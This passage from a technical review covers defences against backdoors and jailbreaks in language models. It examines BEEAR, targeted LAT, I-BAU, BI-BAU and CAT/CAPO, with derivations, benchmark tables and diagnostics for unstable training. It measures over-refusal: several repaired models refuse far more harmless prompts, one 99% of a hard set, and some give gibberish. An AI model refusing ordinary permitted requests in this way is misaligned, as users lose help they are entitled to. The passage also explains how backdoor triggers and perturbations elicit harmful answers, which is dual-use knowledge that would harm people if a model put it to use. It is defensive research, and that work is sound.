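The perturbed harmful prompts are therefore centred exactly where harmless prompts normally are. The model loses the most obvious distinction between the two groups, though it can still separate them by how individual prompts differ from the average. It is therefore essential to include examples of harmless prompts with helpful answers, particularly prompts that sound harmful.

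### Measurements of over-refusal

Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal with OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The figures are the percentages of these prompts that each model refused, so lower is better:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.58 | 9.97 | 1.21 |
| Targeted LAT | 21.51 | 38.44 | 4.67 |
| ReFAT | 16.72 | 29.87 | 3.63 |
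| Deep-Refusal | 18.09 | 32.33 | 3.92 |
| DAT | 15.35 | 27.43 | 3.33 |
| Target-free | 12.48 | 19.52 | 4.15 |

Every method made every model refuse more harmless prompts. Targeted LAT nearly quadrupled the refusal rate on Llama, to more than a third of the prompts. The target-free method raised the rate least on Qwen and Llama, but still roughly doubled it on both. On Mistral, it led to more refusals than ReFAT, Deep-Refusal and DAT, although it also made the model by far the most resistant to jailbreaks. Mistral was the least likely of the three models to refuse harmless prompts, both before training and after every method.

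The target-free method's training data included 1,000 borderline prompts from OR-Bench, separate from the test prompts. The results therefore show how well the method handles the kind of prompt it was trained on, and over-refusal could be higher on harmless requests that look harmful in some other way. On Qwen, over-refusal also rose slightly as the number of directions increased from 16 to 512.

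Sheshadri and colleagues reached a very different conclusion about targeted LAT. They asked GPT-4 to write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and counted refusals by looking for standard phrases. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered all of these requests before training and 99.8% afterwards. The original Llama-2 model answered 97.6%, the version with ordinary refusal training answered 93.6%, and the version trained with LAT answered 96.2%. The perturbations therefore did not appear to increase over-refusal relative to ordinary refusal training.

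Differences in the test prompts probably explain part of the disagreement. The original Llama-3 model refused nearly 10% of the OR-Bench prompts and none of the GPT-4 prompts, so the OR-Bench prompts are evidently closer to the boundary between harmless and harmful. A low refusal rate on easy prompts gives little assurance about prompts near that boundary. The training also differed, since Chen and colleagues used adapters and their own data, while Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with perturbations to the input embeddings.

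In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the repaired models lost less general ability than willingness to help. Ability was measured as the average score on science questions, school mathematics and a test of common misconceptions. Targeted LAT lowered this average by 4.3 percentage points on Qwen, 2.0 on Llama and 1.3 on Mistral, and the target-free method lowered it by 2.6, 0.8 and 0.8 respectively. On Llama, targeted LAT also raised over-refusal by 28 points. When an automatic judge compared the repaired models' answers to everyday instructions with those of the originals, the repaired models won 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

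BEEAR has no comparable measurement of over-refusal. Zeng and colleagues report that their repaired chat models refuse every harmful test prompt that lacks a trigger, but an overly cautious model would also pass that test. MT-Bench scores would fall if a model began refusing ordinary questions, as happened when they removed the utility set. But MT-Bench questions seldom resemble harmful requests, so the score could stay steady even if the model refused many more of the harmless but harmful-sounding requests that OR-Bench tests.

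## How the search and the repair affect each other

BEEAR holds the perturbation constant during the repair, so the defender learns how the best perturbation has changed only when the next search runs. Accounting for this change during the repair could lead to different weights. The indirect part of the hypergradient measures how the change affects the repair loss, and a defender can safely ignore it only for certain relationships between the search loss and the repair loss.

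### Direct and indirect effects of changing the weights

As before, F is the repair loss, G the search loss and δ\*(θ) the perturbation that minimises G. Changing the weights affects the repair loss directly, because the model responds differently to the present perturbation. It also has an indirect effect, because a new search would find a different perturbation. The chain rule adds the two:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}F\big(\theta,\delta^*(\theta)\big) \;=\; \underbrace{\nabla_\theta F}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Big(\frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta F}_{\text{indirect}}$$

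Alternating between search and repair uses only the direct term of the repair loss's gradient. The indirect term is the sensitivity of the repair loss to the perturbation, multiplied by ∂δ\*/∂θ, the rate at which the best perturbation changes with each weight.

The search finds δ\* by taking many small steps, so there is no explicit formula for δ\* to differentiate. But at a minimum of the search loss the slope is zero, so ∇<sub>δ</sub>G(θ, δ\*(θ)) = 0. This must stay true as the weights change, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to θ must also be zero:

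$$\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}G + \nabla^2_{\delta\delta}G\,\frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial \theta} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial \theta} = -\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}G\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}G$$

This result follows from the implicit function theorem. The Hessian $\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}G$ contains the curvatures of the search loss, and the matrix $\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}G$ gives how much each weight changes the slope of that loss. If a unit change in one weight changes the slope by 1 along a direction with curvature 2, the minimum moves by half a unit. With a curvature of 0.01, it moves by 100 units.

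The formula requires that the search loss has continuous second derivatives, that the search has reached a point where the gradient is zero, and that the Hessian there is invertible, which rules out completely flat directions.

### When alternation can ignore the indirect term

In a min-max problem, G = −F, so the slope of F is zero at any perturbation where the slope of G is zero, and the indirect term is therefore zero. The best perturbation still changes with the weights, but a small move away from a maximum doesn't change the loss to first order.

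The argument also holds when the search reaches the edge of a fixed norm ball. The loss may still rise outward there, but δ\* can only move along the edge, and the slope of the loss in those directions is zero.

Danskin's theorem makes this precise without requiring a formula for how δ\* moves. Let φ(θ) be the largest value of L(θ, δ) over all δ in a set S. The theorem assumes that S is compact, which for vectors means closed and limited in size, and that L is continuous, with a gradient in θ that is continuous in both variables. Then for a small step in direction d, the slope of φ is

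$$\varphi'(\theta; d) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} \; d \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, \delta)$$

where S\*(θ) is the set of perturbations that reach the maximum. If only one perturbation reaches it, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to ∇<sub>θ</sub>L at that perturbation. Alternation then takes exactly the right step. If several perturbations tie, the theorem guarantees only directional slopes, a limitation that *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) points out.

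The theorem doesn't require L to be convex in the weights, although the 2021 paper that introduced I-BAU, a backdoor-removal method for image classifiers, says it holds only for convex losses. The confusion may come from a version of the theorem that does assume convexity, such as the one in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which describes the full set of slopes at a point where φ has a kink. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) states the directional formula for a minimum instead of a maximum, and assumes only a compact set and a continuous gradient.

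#### When several perturbations are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem to justify alternating between the search and the repair. They concluded that a small enough repair step against a nonzero gradient, taken at any worst-case perturbation, lowers the worst-case loss. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues gave a counterexample in which such a step raises the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate.

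A case with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose perturbations a and b both produce a loss of 1.0, with gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). A repair step against a with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights by (−0.1, −0.2). The loss under a falls to 0.5, but the loss under b rises to 1.3. A step along the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), would have lowered both losses to 0.9. The worst-case loss can rise even without an exact tie. If the loss under b had started at 0.99, the step against a would still have raised the worst-case loss to 1.29.

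Latorre and colleagues' remedy combines gradients from several perturbations. It searches for the weighted combination that gives the steepest fall in the worst-case loss, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains in a discussion of language tasks. On CIFAR-10, the method improved robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. But PGD still gave better results on networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, two common components of image models. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

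#### When the search stops early

Real searches seldom reach the true maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) extends the theorem to networks whose loss has kinks, and shows that the repair still needs at least one optimal perturbation. In its example, a suboptimal perturbation gives a zero gradient, so training stalls even though the model remains vulnerable.

Alternating between search and repair has still worked well when the search is imperfect. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to adversarial training with PGD, but that such training generally makes image classifiers robust to the perturbations it covers.

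### Why the indirect term can remain in BEEAR

BEEAR's search and repair losses are not opposites, because "Sure" appears only in the search loss and ordinary answers only in the repair loss. With $L^h$ for the average loss on "Sure" and $L^s$ for the average loss on the refusal, a search that reaches a minimum satisfies

$$\nabla_\delta G = \nabla_\delta L^h - \nabla_\delta L^s = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla_\delta F = \nabla_\delta L^s = \nabla_\delta L^h$$

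The search stops where the two slopes balance, which can happen when neither is zero. The repair loss can therefore still change when the perturbation moves, so the indirect term can be nonzero. The loss on ordinary answers doesn't affect this calculation, because the repair computes it without the perturbation.

In BEEAR, a perturbation can improve the search loss without making the refusals as unlikely as possible, because the model has thousands of other tokens to choose from and BEEAR averages over many prompts. The search and the repair would be fully opposed if the model could give only two answers to a single prompt, "Sure" and a one-token refusal, since making one more likely would make the other less likely by the same amount.

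The indirect term can vanish even if the two losses don't add up to zero. The DPO version of targeted LAT gives each prompt its own perturbation, and both of its losses depend on one number, u, the bracketed difference between the preferred and rejected answers. Minimising the repair loss, −log σ(u), raises u, while minimising the search loss, −log σ(−u), lowers it. The best perturbation for the search is therefore the worst for the repair, and alternation is justified if the search finds it. The jailbreak version of targeted LAT, which has separate terms for the two answers, doesn't have this property. The classifier training of Robey and colleagues, where the attacker maximises a margin and the defender minimises cross-entropy, doesn't have it either.

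BEEAR also sets no limit on the length of δ, so its search space isn't compact. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) warns against applying Danskin's theorem when this may be the case. The search loss may have no minimum, in which case δ\*(θ) doesn't exist and BEEAR's result depends on when the search stops. Zeng and colleagues don't estimate the size of the indirect term. BEEAR's low ASRs show that alternation can work without this term, but not whether including it would give a better result.

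### A worked example with two numbers

A model with one weight and a one-number perturbation shows what ignoring the indirect term can cost. Let the losses be

$$G = \tfrac12(\delta-\theta)^2, \qquad F = \tfrac12(\theta+\delta)^2 + \tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$$

The first part of F stands for harm under the perturbation. The second stands for lost usefulness, which is zero when θ is 1. The search always returns δ = θ.

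With δ fixed, the repair minimises F by setting θ = (1 − δ)/2. Starting from θ = 1, alternating full searches and full repairs gives θ values of 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and so on, converging to 1/3. At θ = 1/3, the repair leaves θ unchanged because the direct slope, (θ + δ) + (θ − 1), is zero. F is then 4/9, or about 0.444.

But lowering θ further would also lower δ, and the repair does not account for this effect. Here ∂δ\*/∂θ = 1, so the indirect term is θ + δ, or 2/3 at this point. Substituting δ = θ into F before minimising gives 2θ² + ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1/5, where F = 0.4. Alternation settles at θ = 1/3, where F = 4/9, about 11% higher.

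### How far to repair before searching again

Now suppose the best perturbation changes three times as much with the weight, so that G = ½(δ − 3θ)² and the search returns δ = 3θ. The repair loss is unchanged. With a perfect search in both cases, the table compares a repair that fully minimises F in each round with one that takes a single gradient step at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Round | θ after a full repair | θ after one small repair step |
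|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.25 |

The full repair overshoots because it moves θ a long way to counter the current δ, and the next search then finds an even larger δ on the other side. With small steps, θ converges to 0.2.

The number of repair steps per search determines which of these happens. With Q steps at a learning rate of 0.1, each round multiplies θ − 0.2 by (5 × 0.8^Q − 3)/2. For one step, this factor is 0.5, so the distance from 0.2 halves each round. For seven, it is about −0.98, so θ swings from one side of 0.2 to the other and converges very slowly. For eight, it is about −1.08, so the swings grow.

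More search steps would not help in this example, because the search is already exact. When the search is inexact, more steps bring δ closer to the best perturbation for the current weights, while fewer or smaller repair steps keep the weights from moving far beyond the region where that δ is relevant. Duddu and He's recipe is cautious in both respects, with eight search steps and two repair steps. The example cannot show what ratio suits a language model, because that depends on how much the best perturbation changes as the model's weights change.

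Small repair steps make alternation stable but don't correct its bias. It still settles at θ = 0.2, where the loss is 0.64. The true optimum is θ = 1/17, with a loss of about 0.47, and even θ = 0 gives a loss of only 0.5. Gradient steps that include the indirect term reach 1/17, but only with a learning rate below 2/17, or about 0.12, while taking a single direct step per search converges with any learning rate below 0.4. The hypergradient therefore gives a better final answer in this case but isn't automatically more stable.

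### Fresh or reused perturbations

The defender must also decide whether each search starts from scratch or continues from the last perturbation. BEEAR and I-BAU reset the perturbation δ to zero in every round. Some newer bi-level methods reviewed in *Natural Hypergradient Descent* (2026) instead update both variables together in a single loop, so the perturbation carries over from one step to the next.

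Reusing δ helps when searches are short. In the last example, suppose each round has one search step, which covers half the distance to the best δ, and one small repair step. If δ starts from zero each round, the search stops halfway, at 1.5θ. The procedure settles at θ ≈ 0.29 and trains against a perturbation of 0.43, although a full search would find 0.86, where the loss is 0.91. If δ carries over, the search steps add up across rounds, and the procedure settles at θ = 0.2 with δ = 0.6, as it would with a perfect search.

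The search loss in the example has only one minimum, but a neural network's can have many. A reused perturbation may keep following one of them, and the repair then leaves the others unchanged. A fresh search is more likely to leave an old minimum, though always starting from zero limits the variety of minima it reaches. Random starting points, which Mądry and colleagues used to test their attack, would add variety.

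### I-BAU: using the hypergradient on image classifiers

Yi Zeng, a lead author of BEEAR, had earlier led the development of I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning), which uses the hypergradient to remove backdoors from image classifiers. The defender looks for the shared perturbation that most raises the classifier's average loss on a small set of clean images. Each round has four steps:

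1. Set δ to zero.
2. Take several gradient steps that raise the average loss, keeping δ within a maximum length, which was 10 in the main experiments.
3. Approximate the indirect term with a few iterations of a linear solver.
4. Add the direct and indirect terms and update the weights.

Zeng and colleagues developed I-BAU after finding that simply alternating between searching for a universal perturbation and repairing the model was unreliable. They ran this simpler procedure 20 times on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoor triggered by a small white square. The attack success rate varied widely between runs, and within each run it fell slowly and erratically. With I-BAU, it fell much faster and more smoothly, and a single weight update could be enough to disable the backdoor. Accuracy on clean images was also slightly higher.

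In a comparison with other defences, I-BAU reduced the white-square backdoor's ASR from 98.3% to 12.3% on CIFAR-10, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.4%. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the ASR fell from 99.2% to 3.3%, and accuracy rose. Backdoors with many targets were harder to remove. When seven triggers each led to a different CIFAR-10 class, the average ASR fell from 98.4% to 13.0%, but accuracy fell from 86.0% to 77.4%. For the CIFAR-10 comparisons, the researchers stopped I-BAU at a point where it had lost about as much accuracy as its best rival, a reference that a defender using only I-BAU would not have.

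#### Does the hypergradient explain the improvement?

I-BAU's search maximises the same loss that its repair minimises. As in any min-max problem, the indirect term is therefore zero once the search reaches a point of zero slope. But the implicit formula for ∂δ\*/∂θ is exact only at such a point, so it is an approximation wherever the indirect term could be nonzero.

The researchers justify the approximation by pointing out that optimisation methods based on curvature often tolerate errors in the curvature. That makes the correction plausible when a search stops early, but it doesn't guarantee that the correction is in the right direction. The 20-run comparison can't show whether it is, because the two procedures differed in their search as well as their repair. The simpler procedure built its universal perturbation by adding perturbations fitted to individual images, which can cancel one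 another, whereas I-BAU optimised one shared perturbation directly. A fairer test would run I-BAU's search with and without the indirect term.

I-BAU's convergence theorem also does little to support the experiments. It assumes that the loss is strongly convex in δ, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. The only point of zero slope on such a loss is its minimum, but I-BAU searches for a maximum. The proof treats this search as descent, so the theorem probably needs a loss that curves downwards instead, and a deep network's loss generally has neither shape.

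### BI-BAU: choosing perturbations that make the model forget

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) improves the search in a different way. Its method, BI-BAU (Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning), tries to make the model forget only the backdoor. It does this through catastrophic forgetting, an effect in which neural networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one.

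The theory divides a model's history into three tasks: learning the ordinary skill, learning the backdoor and unlearning the backdoor. The unlearning is complete if the repaired model gives the same answers as a model that never had the backdoor, with and without the trigger. The theory assumes that a network's outputs change in proportion to small changes in its weights. The ideal repair then reverses the weight change that planted the backdoor, without moving the weights in directions that matter for ordinary images.

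Removing a backdoor without harming ordinary skills is easy if the backdoor and ordinary learning changed the weights in perpendicular directions. Suppose ordinary learning moved two weights by (1, 0) and the backdoor moved them by (0, 1). Subtracting (0, 1) removes the backdoor and leaves the ordinary skill intact. If the backdoor instead moved them by (0.6, 0.8), subtracting that change also moves the weights back by 0.6 along the ordinary direction, so the model loses some of its ordinary skill.

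#### A search that uses two models

Zhu and colleagues use this theory to derive what makes a good training example. The backdoored model should assign the altered image to the attacker's class, while a clean model should still classify it correctly. The defender has no clean model, so BI-BAU uses the partly repaired model instead.

Its search therefore uses two models, looking for a perturbation that makes a frozen copy of the backdoored model misclassify an image while the current model still classifies it correctly. It also favours perturbations that move the image's features along the direction where the two models' final layers differ. The repair then trains the current model to label the perturbed images correctly. Extra terms in its loss limit changes to the weights that matter for clean images and encourage changes to those that matter for perturbed ones.

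In BI-BAU, each repair gives the next search a better stand-in for the clean model. The search needs two copies of the model to give different labels to the same image, but the copies are identical at the start, so the repair has to make them differ before the search can succeed. BEEAR's search, by contrast, uses only the current weights.

BI-BAU alternates between search and repair without using a hypergradient. Its two steps are based on the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating something unobserved (in BI-BAU, the perturbed images) and updating the model to fit that estimate. In exact EM, both steps improve the same objective, so alternating between them can't make it worse. BI-BAU lacks this guarantee because its steps only approximate those of EM, and its search and repair losses contain different extra terms.

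#### Results on images

Zhu and colleagues tested BI-BAU against eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18, a common image classifier. The defender had 5% of the clean training data. One version of BI-BAU aims at the attacker's target class, and the other works without this information.

| Method | Average ASR | Average accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.64% | 89.91% |
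| I-BAU | 33.77% | 86.78% |
| BI-BAU, attacker's class known | 4.80% | 85.57% |
| BI-BAU, attacker's class unknown | 1.41% | 85.60% |

I-BAU's average ASR is high mainly because of three attacks. It left an ASR of 46% on one, which blends a faint image into each input, and more than 93% on two others, which poison the training data without changing any labels. It averaged about 6% on the other five. These results weaken the case for the hypergradient as a general remedy, because an accurate correction can't help much if the search finds the wrong perturbation.

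BI-BAU's larger advantage over plain adversarial training appeared when the researchers tried to bring the backdoor back by briefly retraining the repaired models on data that included a few poisoned examples. Across four attacks, plain adversarial training reduced the average ASR to 5.3%, but the retraining raised it to 65.7%. With BI-BAU, the average ASR was 1.6% before the retraining and 5.5% afterwards. Most of this improvement came from the terms that direct the search and the repair towards the backdoor. Removing the terms that protect ordinary skills raised the ASR after retraining only to 6.8%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 84.2% to 80.8%.

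The method works less well when the backdoor shares features with the ordinary task, as the theory predicts. The researchers designed two attacks to create this overlap. BI-BAU still reduced the average attack success rate to about 6%, but clean accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a vision transformer and CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They leave text-generating language models to future work. Applying the method to them would require a new way to judge whether a perturbation preserves a prompt's meaning, since most prompts have no single correct label.

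### Hypergradients in large language models

A hypergradient for BEEAR would be much easier to compute than for many other bi-level problems. In *BLADE* (2026), which selects training data for language models, the inner problem trains the model itself, so the Hessian covers all the weights. With seven billion weights, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. BEEAR's inner problem adjusts only 20,480 numbers, so its Hessian would have about 420 million entries.

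The defender wouldn't need to store even that matrix. *FOSSIL* (2025) describes the standard shortcut, which computes the product of the Hessian and any vector v by differentiating twice:

$$\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}G\;v \;=\; \nabla_\delta\big(\nabla_\delta G \cdot v\big)$$

A method called conjugate gradient uses such products to solve $\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}G\,v = \nabla_\delta F$ for v. One more differentiation, this time with respect to the weights, then gives the hypergradient:

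$$\nabla_\theta F \;-\; \nabla_\theta\big(\nabla_\delta G \cdot v\big)$$

In the last expression, v stays constant during the differentiation. The calculation never forms the enormous table of slopes ∂δ\*/∂θ.

#### An eight-billion-parameter example

*CaLR* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters, which refines many tokens in parallel instead of writing them one by one. The aim was to improve reasoning, not to remove an unwanted behaviour.

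CaLR's inner loop searches for the smallest perturbation to the input's internal representation that would change the model's answer, for example to the opposite of the correct one. The outer training penalises any part of that perturbation outside the steps an expert model has identified as valid causes. This should teach the model to change its conclusion only when the relevant premises change.

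The penalty depends on the weights only through δ\*, so the direct term of its gradient is zero. If CaLR held the perturbation constant, as BEEAR's repair does, the penalty would have no effect on the weights. CaLR therefore has to use the indirect term.

Cai and colleagues add $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\delta\|^2$ to the search loss to make the calculation manageable. This discourages large perturbations and adds α to the curvature in every direction. In a direction with curvature 0.01, changing the slope of the loss by 1 would move the best perturbation by 100 units without this term, but by about 9 with α = 0.1. The search is then less sensitive to small errors, but the problem being solved is slightly different.

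CaLR answered 88.2% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark correctly, compared with 70.3% and 77.2% for two other diffusion models of similar size. This comparison doesn't isolate the hypergradient's effect, because CaLR also learns from the step dependencies identified by the expert model. The result does show that implicit differentiation through a perturbation is practical in a model larger than those BEEAR repaired.

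#### What still stands in the way

The remaining difficulty is accuracy. *Natural Hypergradient Descent* describes the inverse Hessian as the main obstacle to computing hypergradients. According to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), implicit methods lose their guarantees of correctness in large, non-convex problems, where the Hessian may have no inverse and faster approximations usually make the result less accurate. Conjugate gradient also requires the search loss to curve upwards in every direction, which may not be true at the point where a search through a neural network stops.

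Stopping the search after K steps creates a further mismatch, because the implicit formula describes how a search run to convergence would respond to new weights. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) found that this mismatch made implicit gradients less effective than differentiating through the steps actually taken.

Unrolling, which differentiates through the steps of the search, avoids the inverse Hessian and does not require the search to reach a minimum. But as *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)* (2026) explains, the usual form must store the whole path of the search, so memory grows with the number of steps. BEEAR's perturbations take up little space, but each search step also runs the prompts through the language model, and unrolling has to store or recompute the intermediate results of all those runs.

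Using the implicit method in BEEAR would also require changing the search. BEEAR puts no limit on δ, so the search may have no minimum for the formula to describe. Adding CaLR's penalty on the length of δ could create one, but the defender would have to choose the penalty's weight, α, without knowing the trigger. If α is too large, the search will return a small perturbation that doesn't cause the unwanted behaviour.

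## How training becomes unstable and how to tell

A falling loss in ordinary training usually means the model is improving, but in bi-level training the repair loss can also fall because the search has stopped finding good perturbations. The loss curve looks the same in both cases, so the defender has to measure the search and the repair separately and keep checking the model's answers to ordinary prompts.

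Sheshadri and colleagues warn that targeted LAT can be hard to configure. They say the keys to stable training are interleaving ordinary fine-tuning and handling NaNs, the "not a number" values that computers return for invalid arithmetic.

### A search that is too weak

A search may be too weak because it takes too few steps, uses perturbations that are too small, or needs one perturbation to work on too many prompts. The repair then has little to correct, so its loss is low from the start. Chen and colleagues compared four training runs, and the one without perturbations reached the lowest training loss. The problem appeared only when they remeasured the loss on refusals with all 512 perturbations from a full search.

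A defender can run a similar check every few rounds, using a fresh search with more steps than the training search and several random starting points. The check needs this stronger search because one too weak to break the model during training will also fail during the check.

Some evidence suggests that this measurement predicts resistance to real attacks. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained models against targeted perturbations of the input embeddings. Across several versions of the small model Gemma, the loss under such perturbations correlated with the loss under GCG at 0.99. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four models, none of which had a backdoor.

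Logging the share of harmful answers after each update helps show whether the search has had enough steps. In the ten-step search that Chen and colleagues recorded, the share was only 30% after one update and levelled off after two. Stopping after one would have trained the model mostly against perturbations that didn't produce harmful answers. The share kept fluctuating after it levelled off, so one step with little change is not enough to show that the search has converged.

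If a shared perturbation works on some prompts but not others, a smaller batch may help more than extra steps. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of prompts per search from eight to 32, the repaired model became less robust and refused slightly more harmless requests, although its ordinary answers improved a little.

### A search that is too strong

When a perturbation is too large, the perturbed answers become more varied but less harmful. Chen and colleagues saw this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at perturbation strengths above 15. Researchers can therefore tell when the search has gone too far by logging both the variety and the harmfulness of the answers.

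The measure of variety was semantic entropy, which is calculated by grouping answers by meaning and rises as they spread over more groups. It is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and ln 4, or about 1.39, if they divide evenly among four meanings. Incoherent answers can also raise it, so a high value does not prove that the search has found many kinds of failure. The log of the ten-step search therefore also includes the entropy of the harmful answers alone.

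A second warning sign appeared in the repaired model, where over-refusal rose clearly and ordinary answers got worse above the same strength. Its robustness declined only slightly, so a defender who tracked only the ASR could easily miss the problem.

The remedy is to reduce the perturbation until the perturbed answers are both coherent and bad in the intended way. Xhonneux and colleagues set the limit on its size at 0.05 to 0.1 times the average size of each model's token embeddings. When they varied the limit on Gemma, larger perturbations made the model more robust but less useful.

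### A search loss with no lower bound

BEEAR's search can keep lowering its total loss by making an already unlikely refusal even less likely, without making "Sure" more likely. The defender can detect this by logging the two parts of the search loss separately, along with the length of δ. The warning sign is a total that keeps falling while the loss on the target answer stays flat, often with a δ that keeps growing.

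Targeted LAT guards against this with a −log(1 − P) term for the refusal and a norm limit, and the argument for both is mathematical. BEEAR worked well on its original test models without either, so a fixed number of search steps can sometimes be enough.

### Numerical errors

The same −log(1 − P) term can cause numerical errors. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the largest value below 1 is about 0.996, and anything above about 0.998 rounds to 1. If the model gives a refusal token a probability of 0.999, the term may become −log(1 − 1), which is infinite. This can happen before the search takes its first step. It can also happen in the repair, where the term applies to the harmful answer. The error becomes more likely there as the search gets better at eliciting that answer.

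Mathematically, the slope of −log(1 − P) with respect to the token's logit is P, which never exceeds 1. But software that applies the chain rule in two parts multiplies 1/(1 − P) by P(1 − P). When P rounds to 1, the first factor becomes infinite and the second becomes zero, so their product is NaN. If the optimiser uses this gradient, the affected weights become NaN too, and soon every output does.

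One standard remedy is to compute log(1 − P) in 32-bit precision from the logits of all the other tokens. Capping P just below 1 also prevents the error, but it usually sets the gradient to zero above the cap, so training stops correcting the harmful tokens to which the model gives the highest probability. The training code can also check that the loss and gradient are finite before each update and skip the batch if they are not. The defender should count the skipped batches, because they may contain the most effective perturbations.

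Some numerical problems don't produce a NaN. Chen and colleagues' nuclear norm has no unique gradient when some of the changes it compares are redundant. In a test that started from 64 identical columns, one valid gradient would have kept them identical. The software used a different one, and after 100 steps the columns had spread over about 48 effective directions. The actual search starts from random perpendicular vectors, which makes the result depend less on which gradient the software uses.

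### Repair losses that go too far

The repair can also keep optimising a term after it has done its job. Xhonneux and colleagues' first method, CAT, raises the log-probability of a safe answer and lowers that of a harmful one. The second part has no lower limit, so they add a cut-off, c, to each part. For a loss L′ that training tries to reduce, the cut-off works like this:

$$L = \begin{cases} L' & \text{if } L' \ge c \\ 0.999\,c + 0.001\,L' & \text{if } L' < c \end{cases}$$

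Once the loss falls below c, its gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its size. With c = 0.5, a safe token receives the full gradient until its probability reaches e^(−0.5), about 0.61. The paper prints the inequalities the other way round, which would make sense for a quantity that training tries to increase. With an ordinary loss, that version would almost stop training on the worst answers, so the direction is worth checking before copying the formula.

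The −log(1 − P) form is an alternative to a cut-off, but the evidence for it conflicts. Sheshadri and colleagues used it successfully, while Xhonneux and colleagues tried it and could not find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful. Xhonneux and colleagues always used the same short apology as the safe answer, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues generated a refusal for each prompt. The two groups also perturbed different parts of the model, and nobody has isolated which difference matters.

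Xhonneux and colleagues' second method, CAPO, gives the repair a target to stop at. Let h be the bracketed difference in the DPO loss without the factor β, so that h measures how much more the model favours the safe answer than the frozen copy does. DPO's loss keeps falling as h rises. CAPO instead minimises

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β = 0.1, the target is 5, and the loss rises again beyond it. A smaller β sets a higher target, and it made Gemma more robust but less useful. CAPO needs no separate utility set, and it lowered scores on common benchmarks no more than CAT did.

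Cut-offs don't guarantee that a model stays useful. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ran CAT on six models with looser cut-offs than the original, to preserve more of their usefulness. An automatic judge then compared the models' answers with those of an older reference model. Win rates still fell, and the same recipe did much more damage to some models than to others. Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 91% to 16%, Llama-3.1-8B's from 86% to 46%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 91% to 77%.

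#### Damage that the usual scores miss

Benchmarks can miss this kind of damage. R2D2, an earlier defence, trains a model on adversarial text generated by GCG. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained this way refused the command "Tell me a story" but answered a polite request to explain how to build a bomb. The model had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased as commands, as its harmful training prompts were. Common benchmarks such as MMLU are usually run without the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user, so a model that refuses most requests in conversation can still score well.

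Merzouk and colleagues saw a similar failure with targeted LAT on Qwen3-8B. They stopped training when ability scores began to fall, but by then the model refused 99% of a hard set of harmless prompts, up from 53% before training.

Refusal rates can mislead too. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the benign garble rate, the share of answers to harmless prompts that are gibberish. After they retrained Llama-3-8B with Circuit Breakers, a defence that alters activations on harmful prompts, 77% of the model's answers to harmless OR-Bench prompts were gibberish. Its refusal rate on that benchmark fell by 49 percentage points, because gibberish doesn't count as a refusal, and its MT-Bench score dropped by only 0.18.

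The publicly released version of the same defence had a different fault. In 75% of its MT-Bench answers, the model failed to stop and invented further turns of the conversation. Its score still rose from 6.44 to 7.20, apparently because the judge model rewarded longer answers. Wertheizer and colleagues trace the fault to a changed end-of-answer token. BEEAR's defender stops when the MT-Bench score levels off, so answer length is worth logging alongside that score.

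### Combinations that became unstable

Sheshadri and colleagues found that training became unstable when they added LAT to R2D2. They left further experiments to future work, so the cause is unknown. The two attacks may interfere with each other. R2D2 updates its adversarial text only every few training steps, so the text is often fitted to older weights, and a new activation perturbation could make it even less suitable.

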